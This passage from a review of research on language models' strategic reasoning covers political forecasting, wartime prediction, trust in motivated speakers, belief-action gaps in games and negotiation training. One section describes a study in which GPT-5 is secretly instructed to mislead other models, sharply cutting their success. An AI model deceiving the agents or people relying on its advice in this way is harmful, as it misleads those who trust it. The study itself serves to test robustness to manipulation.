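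Better searching would not have been enough, because Opus 4.6 found information about COP30 in its second run and still gave only 35%. It put more weight on the bill's history of delays, which was a poor guide by October. Delays earlier in the year had done the government little harm, but with another one it risked opening the summit without the law.

FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* says outright that the bill passed because of the summit. The timing fits, but the bill might have passed without a summit because the government, the opposition and industry had agreed on 24 September to separate it from an older bill that had drawn most of the complaints. The agent had information about this agreement too, which makes 30% look low even to someone who doubts that COP30 was decisive.

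### More cases, and what the selection leaves out

FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes similar mistakes by the same model. Its main example is President Trump's order in October 2025 to stop all diplomatic contact with Venezuela. Opus 4.6 gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year, although it cited Trump's history of sudden reversals. Trump phoned Nicolás Maduro on 21 November and both confirmed the call, so the forecast scored 0.81. The model also gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct talks, after the speaker of Lebanon's parliament said that a US-led initiative had collapsed. The talks went ahead in December, and that forecast scored 0.94.

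Some motives in these accounts are better supported than others. Opus 4.6 gave a 25% chance that the US government would announce a set of road-safety grants by the end of 2025, because officials were processing grants slowly. Officials announced $982 million in grants on 23 December. FutureSearch argues that they had delayed on purpose to make one large announcement under Trump's name. But officials who were just slow might also have finished shortly before the end of the year, so the outcome doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

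The review gives only limited evidence of how often such errors occur. The researchers looked only at poor forecasts, so they would have missed cases where the agent believed a leader and was right. They also chose some cases because the better forecaster had done better, which makes that forecaster look wise in them. A fairer measure of gullibility would compare the agent's average forecast with how often leaders followed through, across every question on which a leader had announced an intention.

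Liptay and colleagues describe errors about incentives and follow-through as the dominant strategic failures, but don't report how many of the 24 cases fall into each category. They acknowledge that the questions lean towards politics and economic policy, which gives such errors many chances to appear, and that their forecaster may fit these questions too closely. FutureSearch sells forecasting, so it benefits if readers believe that ordinary models miss things its own system catches. It says that people spot these bargaining tactics easily, but the study reports no human forecasts on the same questions.

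The better forecaster's advantage may not come mainly from reading motives. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten themes by their prominence in each forecaster's explanations. The motives and power of key players ranked in the top three for 43% of the better forecaster's explanations and 34% of Opus 4.6's. The gap was much larger for considering how the forecast might turn out wrong, which ranked in the top three for 38% and 10%. But FutureSearch gave its own forecaster a set structure for its explanations, which probably affected these rankings.

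### A war that began after training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on a live crisis, the 2026 war in the Middle East. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised its course. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable outcomes. For each moment, they gave the models news reports from before that moment, starting with 158 articles and rising to 1,787. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

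On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel struck Iran, the models predicted military action. They reasoned that the United States had sent so many forces that it would lose credibility if it withdrew them without major concessions. But when the researchers asked whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 interpreted the forces as leverage for Trump. Claude argued that the deployment itself had made military action more likely, and gave diplomacy a much lower probability.

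Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake in Nigeria, treating a bargaining threat as a commitment. GPT-5.4 and Gemini had leaned towards treating a real commitment as bargaining. A forecaster therefore can't succeed by always believing leaders or always discounting what they say, and does better to ask what they would lose by backing down. The Nigerian union could suspend its strike and threaten another one later, but a government that brings home a large force without gaining anything may make its next threat less credible.

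The models often discounted rhetoric. After the first strikes, Iranian officials threatened severe and unlimited retaliation, but the models predicted that Iran would aim mainly at military targets, reasoning that indiscriminate bombing could provoke a response that ended the regime. They had more trouble judging whose wishes would affect a government's decision. Gemini rated British involvement more likely because opposition politicians were demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes and to the lack of British warships in the Gulf.

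Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals. One example is Claude's point that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover for ships, even if Iran never physically blocked it.

These findings come mainly from the researchers' own reading of the answers, with no comparison to human analysts, and a convincing explanation can still be wrong. The models may also have seen later news. In an answer listed under 28 February, Claude discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March.

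### Speakers with something to gain

Political forecasts require many skills at once. Simpler experiments can isolate one of them, the ability to trust a speaker less when the speaker has a reason to mislead. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a rational listener who considers why someone would make a recommendation. In the paper's formula, a speaker chooses what to say based on *λR*ₗ + (1 − *λ*)*R*ₛ, where *R*ₗ is the listener's gain, *R*ₛ is the speaker's gain and *λ*, from 0 to 1, is how much the speaker cares about the listener.

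Suppose an adviser earns 10 if a client buys a fund that will leave the client 5 worse off. If the adviser puts weight *λ* on the client's payoff and 1 − *λ* on their own, recommending the fund is worth −5*λ* + 10(1 − *λ*) to them, which is positive whenever *λ* is below two thirds. An adviser with *λ* below that level would recommend even a bad fund, so their recommendation gives the client little information.

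In short stories about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied who made a recommendation and what that person stood to gain. They then asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the incentive was and how good the product seemed. GPT-4o's product ratings correlated at 0.91 with what a rational listener would conclude from the model's own ratings of trust and incentives. The reasoning models did worse, with correlations of 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

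The agreement almost disappeared with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. The correlations were all below 0.2 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old models. A sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to between 0.03 and 0.31. Part of the drop may be because every speaker was paid to praise a product, so motives probably varied less than in the stories, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

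*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, and choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, gave them advice. When the researchers secretly told GPT-5 to mislead the six models, their success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points, from about 70%.

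Yet the models could usually tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative restored 18 points of the lost success. Having them judge each suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments restored 36 points. But these remedies reduced success with a helpful adviser by 16 and 17 points, respectively. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

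A model may also attribute selfish or hostile motives less readily than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all gave him higher ratings than people did for concern for others, by 0.6 to 1.6 points on a six-point scale, and lower ratings for self-interest and eagerness to harm the colleague.

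In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. Google's small open model Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. Gemma could therefore recognise malice when the story gave a reason for it, but rarely suggested it otherwise. People's answers may be too cynical about whistleblowers, and a whistleblower's motives differ from a president's.

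FutureSearch advises users to have a model list what everyone involved wants, and then to add any motive it missed. These experiments give that advice some support, particularly the second part. Asking about motives helped the models in the YouTube test only a little, while stating the missing motive changed Gemma's answers a lot.

### Newer forecasters

Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model. FutureSearch ran a later test, with 2,386 new questions, between June and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra, at a low effort setting, scored 0.135. These scores can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 0.131, because the questions were different and some asked for numbers instead of probabilities. FutureSearch also reports a statistical tie between Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The results include no Gemini 4 model. They also include no expert review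 of errors about motives, so a lower score could reflect better research or calibration rather than a better understanding of leaders.

It is also unclear whether models now match the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years earlier.

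Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, compared people and AI systems on the same 99 questions in early 2026. The combined forecast of ten professionals beat that of the best bots by a small margin that could be due to chance. In mid-2025 the professionals had won by a wide margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot in 2026.

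## Why do models fail, and what reduces the failures?

A model can do badly in a conflict of interest for at least five reasons. It may have a wrong belief about the other side, fail to act on a correct belief, concede too easily because its training rewarded agreeableness, plan too few steps ahead, or overlook a motive that nobody has mentioned. The evidence is strongest for the failure to act on correct beliefs. Researchers have reduced several of these failures, mostly in tasks where a program can score the model. Their main results come from models older than the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 generations.

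### Wrong beliefs about the other side

A model can learn how often an opponent makes each move without learning why. Suppose a player of rock–paper–scissors repeatedly plays rock, then paper, then scissors. One opponent chooses at random, and another always copies the player's previous move. Both opponents play each move about a third of the time. The player can only break even against the first but wins every round against the second, because each move in the player's cycle beats the one before it.

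In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such rules. They gave seven model configurations records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and asked them to pick each player's strategy from a list. All seven were less accurate for players who followed a rule than for players who chose actions at fixed frequencies, though for GPT-5 the difference could be due to chance. Longer records did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. A simple statistical program identified every strategy from the records, so they contained enough information.

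A model can match how often a player makes each move and still misidentify the player's strategy. Of 282 strategies that the models identified wrongly, 42% matched the real player's move frequencies almost exactly, so anyone who checked only the frequencies would have missed these errors.

A model can also have more information about its opponent than it puts into words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used a method called probing to examine three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. A model turns its prompt into long lists of numbers, from which it calculates its answer. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model chose a move, in hundreds of games where they knew the hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict the hidden fact, and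 tested it on other games. If the probe predicts well, the model contains the information in an easily readable form. The researchers call this information the model's internal belief, though it need not be a belief in the everyday sense.

In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's answer to a direct question about the same fact. The exception was the secret word in a party game, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe.

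But the internal beliefs were less reliable in more complex settings. In one test, the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt stated each type's strategy, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different strategies in two kinds of round, and sometimes fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when the model had to work out the strategies from each type's payoffs.

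The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other type plays it 40% of the time. Seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. Llama's internal belief changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. A bargainer with this weakness could miss a late sign that the other side is ready to settle.

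### Correct beliefs that don't reach the decision

Turning a belief about an opponent into a choice can take very little arithmetic. Suppose option A yields 4 if the opponent plays A and 0 if the opponent plays B, while option B yields 1 if the opponent plays A and 5 if the opponent plays B. A player who thinks the opponent will play A with probability 0.7 expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from A and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 from B, and should choose A.

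Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had always made this comparison using its internal belief. That figure counts even tiny gains, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's actual choices closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

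The hidden fact in these games was how often the opponent chose each option. A simple formula could estimate this from the moves listed in the prompt almost as well as the probe could, so the probe may have found little more than a tally of past moves. But the gap does not depend on the probe, because the models would also have done better by acting on the beliefs they stated.

Telling a model its own internal belief changed its choices a lot but did not consistently raise its payoff. The models chose poorly partly because they preferred the letter A. A model often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. After the researchers swapped the labels, the models still preferred A, even though it now stood for the other action.

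The main experiments asked for a single letter with no written reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three. The gap between trust and agreement in five-party talks shows that models with reasoning turned on can also fail to use what they know.

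Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a rock–paper–scissors experiment, where they gave models the true record of a game and asked for the next move. GPT-5-mini was right only 70% of the time, even when it had identified the players correctly. Writing out the steps nearly closed the gap, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was right 67% of the time without reasoning and 97% with it.

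### Training that rewards agreeableness

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that this training makes models poor negotiators that settle for an early, modest offer instead of looking for a better one. In their test, a seller bargains privately with three buyers who have different budgets. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning made a sale in 68% of negotiations, but its average price was only 18% of the way from the seller's cost to the list price.

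The low prices could be due to agreeableness or poor inference. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers, but only 38% of its sales went to the one with the largest budget, not much more than the third expected from choosing at random. Agreeableness would not explain this, because even a very agreeable seller would have no reason to avoid that buyer.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings. Sobotka and colleagues made a related comparison and found similar gaps between belief and action in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Training for agreeableness therefore can't be the only cause of those gaps, though it may still make models concede too much.

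### Too little planning ahead

The clearest evidence of short-sightedness comes from agents that harmed themselves by catching all the fish in a shared lake. When Piatti and colleagues warned them about overfishing, the fish lasted longer.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same weakness in a conversation game called Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it. The defender wins by guessing the word first. OpenAI's o3 did well as the defender but struggled as the attacker. The researchers interpret this as skill at reading clues combined with weakness at predicting an opponent's reaction. But attacking may be harder, since every hint that steers the defender towards the word also helps the defender guess it. Scores for human players in both roles would help separate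 these explanations.

### Motives that nobody mentions

A model can also fail because it never identifies a motive. In its first attempt at the Brazilian recycling bill, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the motive created by the approaching COP30 summit because it never searched for the summit.

Prompting a model with the right questions can help. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) asked models acting as buyers to consider the seller's lowest acceptable price, flexibility and likely reaction to the next offer, and reports a substantial improvement. But whoever writes a prompt for haggling already knows that the seller has a hidden minimum price. In politics, the hard part is often thinking of the relevant factor, such as a summit, an election or a personal grudge. Questions about other people can also do harm, as they did in second-price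 auctions, where models tried to outguess rivals whose bids should not have affected their own.

### Simulating the opponent's replies

One remedy is to have a program work through an opponent's possible replies before the model commits to a move. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) presents three versions of this method, tested mainly with the old Llama-2-70B. The program first asks the model for a move many times. It then tells the model that the opponent will probably make one of those moves and asks for a reply. After collecting several replies, it calculates how each would score, keeps the best ones as the new strategy, and repeats the process.

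The simplest version looks for replies only to the latest strategy, so it can cycle, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock replaces scissors. This happened in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among battlefields, each trying to win more of them than the other. An opponent who knew the current strategy could beat it every time. The second version looks for replies to a mix of all earlier strategies, which cut the opponent's expected gain from 1 to 0.22. The third computes an equilibrium among the moves collected so far and looks for replies to that, which cut the gain from 1 to 0.27.

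All three versions outperformed direct questioning in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. They did no better than direct questioning in a game where each player names a number from 11 to 20, and not reliably better in an auction where losing bidders still pay their bids.

The method addresses short-sightedness, and it narrows the gap between belief and action by having a program compare the payoffs. It starts afresh with each game, so it works only where a program can calculate the payoffs, which rules out most political disputes. All the opponents in the main tests were strategies produced with the same model, so the results don't show how well the method would work against people or other models.

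### Training for foresight

Wang, Duan and colleagues tried to build foresight into the model itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each update strengthens the messages that led to a good result and takes no account of how the other player will adapt. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), adds a term for that adaptation. In words, the update to a player's strategy is

direct gain − penalty for drifting from the original model + *η* × (effect of the other's changes on this player) × (effect of this player's changes on the other).

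The number *η* sets the weight of the added term. For example, after a hint works for a Taboo attacker, the defender may learn to distrust similar hints, and the added term is meant to account for this.

The researchers first trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate example dialogues. They then had each model play against itself and used FoPO to update it from those games. The reward came at the end of each game and gave more credit to later messages. The training games were Taboo and a cooperative game in which a speaker helps a listener identify an object by naming as few of its features as possible.

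The gains carried over to seven games not used in training. After training on both games, Llama averaged 60.1 points with FoPO and 56.7 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Qwen averaged 64.3 with FoPO and 62.1 with PPO. But imitation alone had already raised Llama from 51.9 to 57.2, about two thirds of its total improvement. Llama's score on one of the seven games, an auction, fell from 28.9 before any training to 13.3 after FoPO.

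The higher scores show that FoPO training helped, but they are only indirect evidence that the models had been failing to plan ahead. The term FoPO adds to the training concerns how the other player will learn, not what that player will say next.

### Practice with several buyers

Liu and colleagues addressed agreeableness by rewarding profit instead of human approval. They trained Qwen3-30B to sell products to three buyers, played by a version of the same model that had already learned to bargain. The seller could send up to seven messages, with at most three to any one buyer. One buyer could always pay at least the list price, but all three opened with similar low offers, so the seller had to find out which buyer that was.

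When the seller made a sale, its reward was its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost, capped at 1. It got 0 for no deal and −1 for going below its cost or breaking the format. In one test, the cost was $18.75, the list price was $34.99 and the trained seller got $32.50, so it scored (32.50 − 18.75)/(34.99 − 18.75) = 0.85. The penalty for bad deals matters because the small models that Bergemann and colleagues trained without one became more willing to accept bad deals.

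Over 72 updates, the seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals. It took about 30 updates to learn to hold out for the list price while it tested each buyer. The table shows its results on new products. The last two columns are for a harder test with five buyers, nine messages, less predictable budgets and unrestricted opening offers.

| Seller | Average reward, three buyers | Sales made to the richest buyer | Average reward, five buyers | Sales made to the richest buyer |
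|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.580 | 99.5% | 0.540 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 38.2% | 0.400 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 42.9% | 0.241 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.151 | 57.1% | 0.059 | 56.4% |

The trained seller kept its lead with five buyers, but these came from three stages of the same training run that had produced the original buyers, so they were not really new opponents. The seller may have learned how these related buyers give way under pressure, and people or other models might react differently to a seller who keeps repeating the list price. The trained seller closed only 71% of deals in the harder test, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, so its advantage came from higher prices.

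### Feedback on one's own gain

Training is expensive, but Oh and colleagues found that putting a formula in the prompt can also help. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, covers nine kinds of market, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. The formula scores a purchase from 0 to 3 by adding three parts with roughly equal weights. The researchers chose the weights to fit people's judgements of which negotiations had gone better for the buyer.

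The first part is how far the price is below the buyer's limit, divided by the difference between that limit and the seller's cost. The second is how far the price has fallen from the seller's opening price, divided by the difference between the opening price and the cost. The third is how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. Suppose a seller opens at $550, the buyer's limit is $500 and the cost is $400. A price of $450 scores 50/100 = 0.5 on the first part and 100/150 = 0.67 on the second.

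The buyer doesn't know the cost, so the model is prompted to estimate it, update its scores during the talks and aim for the highest total. This ties the value of each possible price directly to the model's belief about the seller. Aiming for the highest total also gives the model a reason not to concede easily.

Putting the formula in the prompt raised the average score of six models from 1.58 to 1.75 when they bought a single product from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. They closed about 96% of deals with or without it, so the gain came mainly from better prices. GPT-5.1 in reasoning mode also improved, from 2.00 to 2.13. However, the main score uses the same formula, so the models had the exact grading rule. The researchers report that ordinary measures such as price and profit agree with the main results.

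They also trained gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred, all from markets that allowed deception, and tested it in all nine markets against a seller not used in training. Its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 in markets with several products but barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332, in those with only one. The training therefore helped against a new seller only where the buyer could switch products.

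### Will these failures pass?

One argument is that these weaknesses are temporary, because more capable models that reason for longer will work out the right move themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 often failed to choose correctly between two options. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra made almost no serious errors in much harder card games. The improvements in GPT-5.4 mini and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning also fit this argument.

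More reasoning has not helped everywhere, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same on AgoraBench with its reasoning mode on or off. In the market with five buyers, GPT-5.1 earned more with high reasoning but sold to the richest buyer much less often. Without reasoning, it mostly talked to one buyer, and in that market the richest buyer usually made the highest opening offer. With reasoning, it contacted nearly four buyers on average and often chose the wrong one.

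A contrary argument, which applies mainly to unstated motives, is that models learn from text, and people rarely write down motives that would embarrass them. A minister who delays a bill to please a donor will publicly give another reason, and most news reports will repeat it. Reinforcement learning can correct a model only if its answers can be graded. A program can easily grade a sale price, but it can't look up why the minister delayed the bill. It could grade a forecast of the vote, but that would only indirectly test whether the model understood the motive.

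Models can still learn about hidden motives from memoirs, court records and leaked documents, which often reveal them later, so this argument is probably too strong if it rules that out. Grading a model's forecasts may also teach it something about motives, because ignoring them makes its predictions worse. The small Gemma model readily mentioned malice once a story included a grudge, which suggests that it had learned about such motives but seldom mentioned them without a cue.

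Both arguments could be right, since models may stop making calculation errors but still find it hard to infer unstated motives. Researchers could test the first argument, that the weakness is temporary, by repeating the belief experiments with GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 models, using new games and allowing the models to reason. The results would count against that argument if these models stated accurate beliefs about their opponents but still lost as much as older models by not acting on those beliefs.

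Testing the second argument requires cases in which the truth came out only after a model's training ended, such as political disputes whose private records were released later. Researchers could give the model the earlier news reports and, without suggesting any motives, ask it to explain what each side was doing. If newer models named the motives in those records as often as experienced political analysts did, without naming many false ones, it would be hard to argue that text and gradable tasks teach models little about motives.
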